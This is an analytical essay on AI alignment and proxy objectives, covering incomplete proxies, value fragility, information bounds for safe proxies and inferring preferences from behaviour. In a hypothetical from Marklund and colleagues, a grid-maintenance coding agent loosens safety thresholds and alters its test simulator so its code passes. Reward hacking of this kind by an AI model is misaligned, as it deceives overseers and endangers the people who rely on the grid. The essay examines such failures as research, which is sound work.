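Their theorem is that Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, V can end up below any given level if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, this applies if the cost and value of each feature don't depend on the levels of the others, a unit of any feature always costs at least some minimum amount, and the returns from each feature diminish towards zero. Diminishing returns, at least, are very common, so the theorem looks quite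 general.

One of Neth's two objections is that the theorem describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and the actual floors may not be. The principal who starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness and still gains from the program, because beauty can't go below zero. Compactness is therefore too weak to show that a given program will do harm.

Neth also thinks the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we squeeze V into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)). The ranking of outcomes doesn't change, and maximising happiness alone still lowers the principal's utility, from 0.998 to 0.986. But every affordable outcome now has a utility of at least 0, and if we ignore the floors, the set of affordable outcomes extends downward without limit. Compactness therefore fails, even though the program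 does exactly the same thing as before.

This second objection seems a little unfair to the theorem, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were asking about unlimited losses, which are impossible if utility has a lower limit. But the objection does show that Compactness is the wrong test for whether a proxy does harm. The model has no uncertainty, so the ranking of outcomes is enough to decide whether the principal has ended up worse off, and Compactness depends on more than the ranking.

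### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires at least one omitted feature to be above its floor in every outcome that is best for the principal. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors, so when the condition holds, the program won't reach a best outcome. The condition holds for happiness and beauty, where the best outcome has beauty at 3.32, and fails for x + 2y, where the best outcome has x at zero.

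Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If the features were people dividing up a budget, a good settlement would give something to at least one person who missed the meeting. The analogy is only suggestive, since a feature has no claim to a share and may be worth less than the resources it would use. But when a proxy includes only two of forty features, it would be surprising if none of the other thirty-eight were worth any resources.

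The program can miss the best outcome and still improve things. *Actual Balance* is a stronger condition, which requires that some omitted feature starts above its floor and that every possible outcome with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. The program ends with that feature at its floor, so it must leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. In the example, no possible outcome without beauty has a V above 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for a principal who starts at (3, 3), where V is 6, and fails for one who starts at (2, 2), where V is 4.

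Both conditions require less of V than Compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which outcomes are best, so people who doubt that anyone has a precise utility function can still accept the argument.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. Once you grant that losing all of some omitted feature would be worse than the present, whatever you got in return, there isn't much left to prove. The condition is useful because it gives the principal a specific question to ask. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significance. The condition seems plausible there because the department already has something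 to lose. It's less plausible for a traveller who hasn't bought a ticket yet, since even a miserable journey may be better than not going.

### When more measurement is worth the cost

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the V of the best possible outcome minus the V of the outcome that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the V of the starting point minus the V of the outcome that maximises the proxy. Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal loss, and Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual loss.

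| Starting point | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Suppose the principal could measure beauty at some cost and then maximise V itself. Neth observes that this beats maximising the proxy if it costs no more than the ideal proxy loss, here 2.40. But the principal can also do nothing. If measuring beauty costs 1, a principal who starts at (3, 3) would end with 6.64 − 1 = 5.64, which is better than the 4.25 from the proxy but worse than the 6 from doing nothing. When the actual proxy loss is positive, measurement is worthwhile only if it costs less than the ideal loss minus the actual loss, which is 0.64 in this case. For the principal who starts at (2, 2), the limit is the full 2.40.

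With more features, measuring one more of them may not be worth anything by itself. In the recommender example, V starts at 16, and optimising a proxy that adds up one, two, three or all four features brings it to 10, 14.1, 17.3 or 20. A designer with a one-feature proxy gains nothing by measuring only a second feature, because V would still be higher with the system switched off. The third feature brings V above its starting value, so a designer who gave up after seeing no benefit from the second would have given up too early.

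Nobody can calculate these losses exactly without knowing V, which is the function the principal couldn't write down. A rough judgement might be enough if the floor is obviously terrible. Measuring a feature also doesn't guarantee that the program will preserve it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* describes a restaurant agent that can sacrifice customer satisfaction completely if the weights are wrong, even though its proxy includes both satisfaction and meals served.

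 That 2026 paper gives the agent accurate data on both features, so better measurement wouldn't help.

### Slow programs, short lists and limited control

The theorem describes where the program ends up but not how long it takes to get there, which Neth regards as the model's most important limitation. A recommender that changes gradually might do more good than harm for years, and its owners can change the proxy in the meantime. A flight agent that sorts a database by price reaches the maximum of its proxy at once, which leaves no time for such a change.

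But there is another reason the theorem doesn't apply to the flight agent. The third step of the proof requires trades of any size, such as one more minute of waiting for a few cents off the fare. A list of forty tickets contains no such trades, and the cheapest ticket may happen to have a short layover. So the agent only tends to choose long layovers, and only if airlines charge less for worse trips. An agent that can combine tickets from many airlines has far more trades available and fits the model more closely.

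The model also assumes that the program can lower every omitted feature and use what it saves. A flight agent cannot turn the traveller's friendships into a cheaper fare, so it leaves them alone. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure, but thinks it unwise to rely on that, since outside events can also push the world into a range where the proxy no longer works.

Agents tend to gain more control as they get more tools. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this makes omissions steadily worse, because tools can interact in pairs and each interaction can go well or badly. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one feature, 10 tools give 55 features and 50 tools give 1,275. Designers who can check five features per tool would cover 91% of the features with 10 tools and 20% with 50. However, this calculation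 counts every interaction equally, and most pairs of tools probably matter very little.

Wang and Huang also reject the suggestion that one overall score could cover all the interactions, arguing that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves the other dimensions uncontrolled. This can't be right as a general argument, because true utility is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would neglect nothing. How much goes uncontrolled depends on how many features affect the score.

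### When features help each other

In the cases so far, giving up an omitted feature has always freed some resources. Economists who study jobs with several tasks call two tasks *substitutes* if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and *complements* if it lowers that cost (summarised in Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026, *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*).

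Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills (x) but not higher-order thinking (y). Suppose a teacher who maximises x faces the constraint x² + y² ≤ 100. Then y falls to zero and x + y is 10, when it could have been 14.1. Now suppose that pupils who think well also learn the basics more easily, so the constraint is x² + y² − xy ≤ 100. Test scores are now highest when x is about 11.5 and y is about 5.8, so x + y is 17.3, out of a possible 20. The teacher still neglects thinking somewhat but no longer abandons it, because teaching some of it raises test scores. Wang and Huang similarly describe omitted features as "free-riding" on effort that the agent puts into correlated ones.

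An omitted feature can still be dropped even if it complements the proxy. If teaching thinking also directly uses 12y of the teacher's resources, the constraint becomes x² + y² + 12y − xy ≤ 100. Thinking still makes the basics easier to teach, but this saves less than teaching thinking uses, so the teacher drops it again. The omitted feature survives only if cutting it would leave fewer resources for the proxy.

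Holmstrom and Milgrom work out what this implies for the size of the reward. If the tests are perfectly accurate and teachers do some of both kinds of teaching, the best reward for an extra unit of basic skills is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of basic skills and of thinking. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of thinking raises its own marginal cost. With B₁ = B₂ = 1 and C₂₂ = 2, the reward for basic skills, which are measured, should be 1.5 if the two are complements with C₁₂ = −1, and 0.5 if they are substitutes with C₁₂ = 1. So it makes sense to reward the measured feature for more than it is worth when more of it lowers the marginal cost of the other.

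Features can also be complements in a different sense, when one is worth little to the principal without the other. This has the opposite effect. Suppose the recommender's value, V, were the product of its four features instead of their sum. Optimising a proxy that left out only well-being would drive well-being to zero, and V would then be zero however high the other three features were.

Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a case like this to explain why contracts for home renovation so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. They assume that the homeowner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract then has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. With a bonus, the contractor would put all their effort into finishing on time. With a fixed wage, the contractor is still willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't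 mind how they divide it, so they do what the homeowner asks.

### Agents that already care about the rest

A fixed wage works because the contractor will do a reasonable job without a bonus. A program that only maximises its proxy has no such tendency, but a language model may have a similar one. A flight-booking agent that treats each hour of travel as a $10 cost will avoid the worst layovers even if the traveller mentions only the fare.

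Wang and Huang model an agent that optimises a mix of the proxy and the principal's own values, where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the proxy. A feature with a weight of 1 in both the proxy and the principal's values also has a weight of 1 in the agent's choices. An omitted feature that matters just as much to the principal has a weight of only 1 − λ. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into omitted features than the principal would want, and usually puts in less. They call this a structural equilibrium that designers can't simply fix.

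However, the loss can be small. Suppose there is one included feature and one omitted feature, and the amount of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The principal would like the effort to be split equally.

| Weight on the proxy (λ) | Effort on the omitted feature | True utility, as a share of the best possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 77% |
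| 1 | 0% | 71% |

An agent that gives the principal's values half the weight loses only 5%, even though it spends well under half the ideal effort on the omitted feature. This is partly because the square root makes the first bit of effort on anything extremely productive. Wang and Huang note that if it were less productive, the agent might abandon the feature entirely. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. A simple version for the flight agent would be to ask for "a flight" and then for "the cheapest flight", and see how much longer the second trip takes.

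## How close to the true values the function must be

An agent that gives some weight to everything its principal cares about will probably still get some of the weights slightly wrong. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky wrote, "A single blow and all value shatters." He thought that a small mistake in a system's values could be enough to ruin the future.

His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition would work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether they were based on anything real. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them.

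Yudkowsky argued that the usefulness of trying new things wouldn't be enough to preserve variety, because most maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient and then spend most of their time repeating the best option they had found. He thought that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that these examples remove a value completely, so we can't learn much from them about smaller errors, which seem more relevant to a system trained on a lot of data. By the same reasoning, she writes, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. But programs that learn to draw faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose.

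Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that leaving a feature out of the proxy can be disastrous. It's less clear what happens when the proxy is nearly right and the search is unlimited, and the answer depends a lot on what "nearly right" means.

### A limit on the largest error

Suppose the flight agent's proxy values every ticket in dollars, and is never wrong by more than $50 about any ticket the search can reach. The agent buys ticket p, and the best ticket is t. Then

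V(p) ≥ U(p) − 50 ≥ U(t) − 50 ≥ V(t) − 100

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the agent buys the ticket with the highest U. So the traveller loses at most $100, even if the agent searches every ticket in the world. In general, if the error is never more than ε, maximising the proxy leads to an option whose true value is at most 2ε below the best available.

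In this sense, a nearly right proxy is safe. *On the fragility of values* similarly concludes that values are reasonably robust once someone has fully spelled them out, and that the fragility lies in how they are first defined.

A test on a sample of options doesn't establish such a limit, for the same reason that a high match rate could hide the two-day layover.

### One wrong entry

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and colleagues model researchers who train an agent, check that its value function is close enough to the human one, and then let it optimise the world with increasing power. They study which value functions can pass this check.

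They define an *optimiser* by how it changes a probability distribution over states of the world. With zero power, it leaves the distribution unchanged. As its power grows, the average score never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on states with scores close to the maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × score), where k is the power, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

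A proxy is *catastrophic* if unlimited optimisation of it takes expected true utility to its lowest possible value, and *η-catastrophic* if expected true utility ends up at η or below. Both definitions are demanding because the result must hold for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives each state a nonzero probability.

The simplest version of the model has finitely many states and scores between 0 and 1. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent controlling two switches at a railway junction, with a train approaching each one. The proxy is right about three of the four settings.

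| Switch setting | True utility | Proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If all four settings start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimiser gives these results.

| Power (k) | Chance of a crash | Expected true utility | Expected true utility if the proxy were correct |
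| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

With four settings, anyone could check the whole table. But a junction with 20 switches has 2^20 settings, or just over a million. A test that allowed errors in one setting in a million would still allow one wrong entry, which is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove that if no state has a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass unless the test is so strict that only the true function passes.

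A world with more perfect states tolerates a higher error rate, because a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of them as well as about the worst state. But suppose sending both trains straight were worth exactly 1, and the proxy's only mistake were still to score the crash at 1. The two settings would tie, and the Boltzmann optimiser would cause a crash half the time. That doesn't count as catastrophic under the definition, because a different optimiser could have put all the probability on the safe setting.

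### A spike too thin to find

Because most things don't come in a short list of settings, the second version of the model treats the state of the world as a point in a box with any number of dimensions. Both value functions are continuous and take values from 0 to 1. The test is also more forgiving, requiring only that the proxy is rarely wrong by more than some tolerance at randomly chosen points.

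Cross and colleagues prove that whatever the true function is, and however strict the test, some catastrophic proxy will pass unless the test demands perfection. They copy the true function and add a thin spike at its worst point, so that the worst state gets the highest score. The spike can be as thin as the test requires, so a random sample can easily miss it, though a wide enough search will find it. Testing the worst point itself hardly helps, because the spike can go right next to it.

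Cross and colleagues show that a proxy with such a spike can exist, but they have no estimate of how often training would produce a bad proxy. They concede that their construction is "not particularly natural", and they expect that with a strong test the most natural proxies would be well aligned. An estimate would require a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. They suggest one that favours simple functions, since trained models tend to be biased towards simplicity, but the estimate would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

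Requiring the proxy to change gradually works quite well at preventing large errors in small regions when there is one dimension, but not when there are 100. A region that covers 0.1% of a line is so narrow that a gently varying proxy can't go from right to badly wrong inside it. In 100 dimensions, a cube with sides 93% as long as those of the whole box fills less than 0.1% of the volume. A proxy could climb gently to a disastrous peak in the middle of that cube and still be wrong in less than 0.1% of the box. The theorem therefore seems less artificial than its proof, because the error needn't look like a spike when the options vary in many ways.

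### The right features at the wrong exchange rates

The third version gives the agent every feature that people care about, and true utility and the proxy both rise whenever any feature rises. They can differ only in how they trade features off against each other. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes where no feature can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some outcome on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

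In the restaurant example, suppose the owner's true utility is 2s + m, where s is satisfaction and m is meals served, but the agent maximises the proxy s + 2m. The restaurant now has 5 of each, for a true utility of 15. If the agent can reach any combination with s² + m² ≤ 100, maximising the proxy gives a true utility of 17.9, compared with a possible 22.4. The owner is better off than before, even though the proxy's exchange rate is wrong by a factor of four. If the limit is instead s + m ≤ 10, the agent drops satisfaction to zero and true utility falls to 10, when it could have been 20. The same error now leaves the owner worse off because, along a straight frontier, the agent can keep trading satisfaction for meals at the same rate until no satisfaction is left.

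The theorem also implies a limit on the damage. An agent that values both features won't close the restaurant, because an outcome with neither satisfaction nor meals isn't on the frontier. A proxy of this kind can lead to the worst possible outcome only if that outcome is on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues say is possible but "not terribly natural".

Small errors in the exchange rates also do limited harm, at least for weighted sums of features that can't go below zero. If no weight is off by more than 20%, the proxy's score for any outcome is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one. The outcome with the highest proxy score must then have at least two-thirds (0.8/1.2) of the best possible true utility. Losing a third may be a lot, but the loss can't exceed that share however powerful the agent becomes. For a proxy of this type to be catastrophic, some weights must be very wrong or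 the formula must not be a weighted sum.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

In the railway example, the setting that scores highest on the proxy is the worst possible one, which is what a malicious agent would choose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the worst case is the wrong standard for judging misalignment, because the usual worry is that an agent will cause a disaster as a by-product of pursuing something else. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest without meaning to harm the animals.

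They propose two other reference points. *Baseline value* is the true utility people can expect if they never switch the agent on. *Orthogonal value* is the true utility of a future that has nothing to do with what people want (technically, one drawn from the simplest possible distribution that is independent of their preferences). An agent's performance is then catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

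V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal)

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the present better than an arbitrary arrangement of the world. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. A billion cells filled at random, or only with air, would contain no city, but they would also be very unlikely to contain the buildings shaped like giant spiders that the player dreads. So the orthogonal value is terrible for the player, but far better than the worst case.

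Suppose the signalman on the railway normally sends both trains straight, which gives a baseline utility of 0.9. Setting the switches at random gives 0.5 on average, so a crash, at 0, is much worse than undoing all of the signalman's work. Optimising a proxy with a random mistake would seldom lead to the very worst state, but in most complicated environments an arbitrary state is bad enough.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

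In an earlier 2026 paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy tried to show that bad proxies are the normal case. They asked how much information about people's values a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and the designer must choose it before the agent learns about its environment.

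A humanoid robot with a random, untrained network for a brain is useless but harmless, because it falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random goal would probably be a catastrophe, because it would do everything in its power to rearrange the world to suit that goal. The safety threshold lies somewhere between these two levels of competence.

Their lower bound on the information is

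bits ≥ D / p

The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring about exactly that outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. In the formula, p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One comes up heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold. The other does so with a probability equal to the baseline, which here means roughly what the principal gets from an agent that maximises a goal unrelated to anyone's values. (Formally, it is the average true utility in that case plus half a standard deviation.) If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01, then

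D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case, roughly as follows. An agent will open one of a million sealed envelopes, each containing a long list of outcomes, 1% of which are safe. It will then choose the outcome on that list with the highest proxy score. If the proxy contains no information about people's values, the choice will be safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per envelope. The designer doesn't know which envelope the agent will open, so the proxy has to cover all of them. Because the outcomes' values are independent, information about one envelope doesn't help with the others.

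The table shows how the bound changes with the two inputs, for a threshold of 0.5.

| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 4.7 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 5.6 million bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |

The requirement depends far more on attainability than on the baseline. Making the baseline a hundred times smaller only about doubles the requirement, while making attainability a thousand times smaller multiplies it by a thousand.

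Getting 2.3 million bits from questions with two options would take at least 2.3 million answers, since each answer provides at most one bit. The forty or so questions in the transplant survey, with three possible answers each, could provide at most about 63 bits. But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. Language models learn from far more text than that, and much of it is about what people like and dislike. A requirement of this size is not obviously out of reach, but the bound is a minimum, so meeting it doesn't make a proxy safe.

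Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent optimises a proxy based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer could patch any one such failure after noticing it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the grid might take terabytes of data, and that a full contingency plan might need to include millions or billions of outcomes.

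This seems to count the bits needed to describe a safe outcome completely, whereas D depends on how hard it is to pick out any one safe outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes about seven bits, however long its full description is. It would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2^(8 trillion). Perhaps they are that rare, just as random blocks in Minecraft almost never form a city. But then a few general facts about cities would rule out nearly all of the bad arrangements, and the theorem doesn't account for such facts.

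### Learning about many outcomes at once

The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad doesn't help predict the value of any other. But a traveller who hates a 30-hour layover in Doha will probably hate a 31-hour one too, and a rule such as "no overnight layovers" excludes thousands of tickets at once.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, and the clusters are independent of one another. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the most attainable cluster.

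They argue that this doesn't help much. If similar outcomes are always attainable together or not at all, a cluster is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it, and the bound is as large as before. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Suppose instead that a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance of reaching the cluster is then about one in 1,000, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2,300.

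Broad clusters could reduce the bound further. "The grid works about as well as it did last year" covers a huge number of possible logs and sensor readings, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them. If people were about equally happy with all of these, p would be close to 1 and the bound would be only two or three bits. The theorem would then no longer be a reason to think a short proxy is unsafe, though this wouldn't prove that it is safe.

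So the argument depends on an empirical claim that the mathematics doesn't prove, which is that acceptable outcomes don't form a large, recognisable group that an agent can usually reach. This might be true for very ambitious goals, but it seems doubtful for a modest task such as keeping the lights on.

### Does training produce bad proxies?

Grace asks how large the errors are likely to be. She points out that people probably have somewhat different values from one another, even after much reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it controlled should be no worse in expectation than one controlled by another person. Someone who believes that value is very fragile could accept this and conclude that other people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless too, but few would find that conclusion attractive. Grace concludes only that it isn't enough to show that the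 match will be imperfect. What matters is whether it is close enough, and nobody knows how close it needs to be.

Grace also says that she can't describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues have since described catastrophic differences that are slight in the sense that a test on random states would rarely detect them. But Grace seems to mean small changes in weights, such as valuing satisfaction a little more relative to joy, and the two-thirds limit suggests she is right about those.

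Her analogy with faces is less convincing. Image generators produce typical faces, which have noses. A program that maximises a learned score is more like a program that searches for the image a face detector scores highest, and that image may not look like a face to anyone. Learning what good outcomes are usually like is much easier than learning a score that stays accurate for the strangest outcome a search can find.

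The same problem affects arguments from how well language models behave. In 2023, people debated whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should become more optimistic, since GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and act within moral constraints pretty well. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* agrees that these researchers never thought the difficulty was getting an AI to understand human values. But he recalls that they also emphasised the problem of identifying the right values, which is where GPT-4's performance seems most relevant. If a model can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, designers could use its judgements as the proxy. That proxy would be far better than anything a programmer could have written by hand in 2009, but it would still be a proxy, and answering ordinary moral questions well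 tests it only on ordinary cases.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that we should expect some error however good the training is. The model may be too small to represent the best function. It learns from a limited sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best fit to that sample. It can also learn misleading patterns from the sample. For example, a model trained on photographs of insects may associate insects with leaves, and then fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. They conclude that a trained model almost surely never satisfies its objective exactly, even if the objective is perfect.

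That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that the error is dangerous. If the function is never off by more than ε, optimising it gives an outcome at most 2ε worse than the best available. Maier and colleagues reply that without a mathematical description of the errors, nobody can tell which are harmless and which lead to collapse, or predict when collapse will happen. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. This argument is about who has the burden of proof, and it's reasonable if a mistake would be irreversible. But it gives no reason to think that collapse is likely, even though they call it plausibly the default.

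### What each side would have to show

The disagreement is mostly about how the proxy's errors are distributed. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, where the best is worth 0.9 and most are worth very little. One proxy is exactly right about 99.99% of them and gives the other 100 random scores between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of those scores is above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%, so a program that searches every outcome will almost certainly choose one more or less at random. A second proxy is wrong about every outcome, but never by more than 0.05. It is much safer, because the outcome the program chooses will be worth at most 0.1 less than the best.

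People who think small errors are likely to be disastrous would have to show that training tends to produce functions that badly overrate at least a few outcomes the agent can reach, though these need not include the worst possible state. They would also have to show that these errors persist as the training data grow, and that people's values don't fall into broad clusters that a model can learn from a manageable number of examples. Counting the ways a proxy could go wrong doesn't establish any of this.

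To show that learned values are close enough to the true ones, someone would have to put a limit on the error among the outcomes that score highest under a hard search, or show that this error shrinks as models improve. Good average accuracy doesn't establish either. One test would be to search increasingly hard for outcomes that score well on a learned proxy, and have people judge the top-scoring outcome each time. If their ratings rose along with the scores, that would be much stronger evidence than another million correct answers about ordinary cases. But the test would only cover outcomes people can judge, and a sufficiently capable agent might well find others.

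## Why the function may match no actual person's values

A person may have no true utility, V, for a ticket, and then there is no obvious right answer against which to judge a proxy. Their choices may contradict each other or fit many different sets of values equally well. The person may also change their mind or want something that doesn't exist. Developers also fit many proxies to the choices of several people at once, and those people may disagree.

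### Choices that fit no utility function

The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate expected utility theory. In the version on a Columbia University lecture slide, *Violation of Substitution*, the first choice is between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The second is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many people take the certain $3,000 in the first choice but prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

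No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. Let getting nothing have a utility of 0 (the zero point is arbitrary), and let $3,000 and $4,000 have utilities a and b.

1. Someone who prefers the certain $3,000 must have a > 0.8b.
2. Someone who prefers the 20% chance of $4,000 must have 0.2b > 0.25a.
3. Multiplying both sides of that by 4 gives 0.8b > a, which contradicts step 1.

Dislike of risk can't explain the pattern. A cautious person with a = 0.9b, for example, would also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000.

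Most people don't contradict themselves in this way. *Violations of Expected Utility* (Dean, 2017) gives figures for the same choices with prizes of $8 and $10. 55% of people chose the smaller prize both times and 14% chose the larger prize both times, so expected utility theory fits 69% and fails for the other 31%.

A program can still fit a utility function to such a person, but it has to treat one of the choices as a mistake. Suppose someone makes both of Allais's choices every time, and the program uses the Bradley–Terry model. The gap in expected utility between the two long shots is always a quarter of the gap between the other two options, so the model gives a mistake between the long shots a higher probability. The best fit predicts that this person will take the certain $3,000 85% of the time, but will take the 20% chance of $4,000 only 39% of the time. In fact they always take it,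 so a program choosing for them would get that choice wrong.

It is arguably a mistake to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose a person with these preferences has a 75% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise gets to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. In advance, these options amount to a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, so the person would instruct a program to gamble. If they then reached the choice, they would want the program to take the certain $3,000 instead.

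On the other hand, they may reasonably hate the thought of ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed $3,000. If that counts as a worse outcome than getting nothing without having turned anything down, a utility function can fit both choices. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the psychologists Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational in Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

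Redescribing the outcomes also makes it a little too easy to fit a utility function to a person's choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that if utility functions can take any form, one of them assigns a score of one to exactly what the person did and zero to everything else. This function fits the person's past choices perfectly but can't be used to predict their next one.

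Sometimes a person has no preference for a utility function to match. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better, even after an extra $100 makes one slightly more attractive. The options can't have been equally good to that person, because the $100 would then have decided the choice. But a utility function gives each option a number, so one option must rank higher or the two must be equal.

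Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. This objection therefore probably doesn't apply to the flight agent, but it does apply to an agent that advises people on whether to emigrate.

### The same behaviour from different values

Consistent choices don't reveal a person's values either, unless the program has an accurate model of how the person makes mistakes. Suppose a traveller always books in the last week and pays $200 more than they would have a month earlier. Each row of the table fully explains this behaviour.

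| What the traveller values | How they choose | What a helpful program would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping plans open, at more than $200 a trip | Pick the best option | Book late |
| Saving money | Put off dull tasks | Book early |
| Losing money | Act as though they wanted to save it, but put off dull tasks | Buy the most expensive ticket |
| Nothing | Follow a fixed habit | Anything |

Watching the traveller in other situations would help to separate the two sensible explanations. If they also file their taxes late, when waiting doesn't keep any plans open, they probably put things off. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observation alone can never show which explanation is right, even if the program knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They divide behaviour into a *reward function*, which represents the person's values, and a *planner*, which turns values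 into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This follows immediately, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Whatever the program does, its loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour is at least half of what the worst possible policy could lose.

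Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "They value doing exactly what they do" adds almost nothing to that, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the values and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. A realistic account is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. The comparison also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

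People nevertheless interpret each other fairly well, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption in the Bradley–Terry model is that people choose what they prefer more often than not. Learning preferences may therefore still be possible, but the designer's assumptions always determine part of what is learned.

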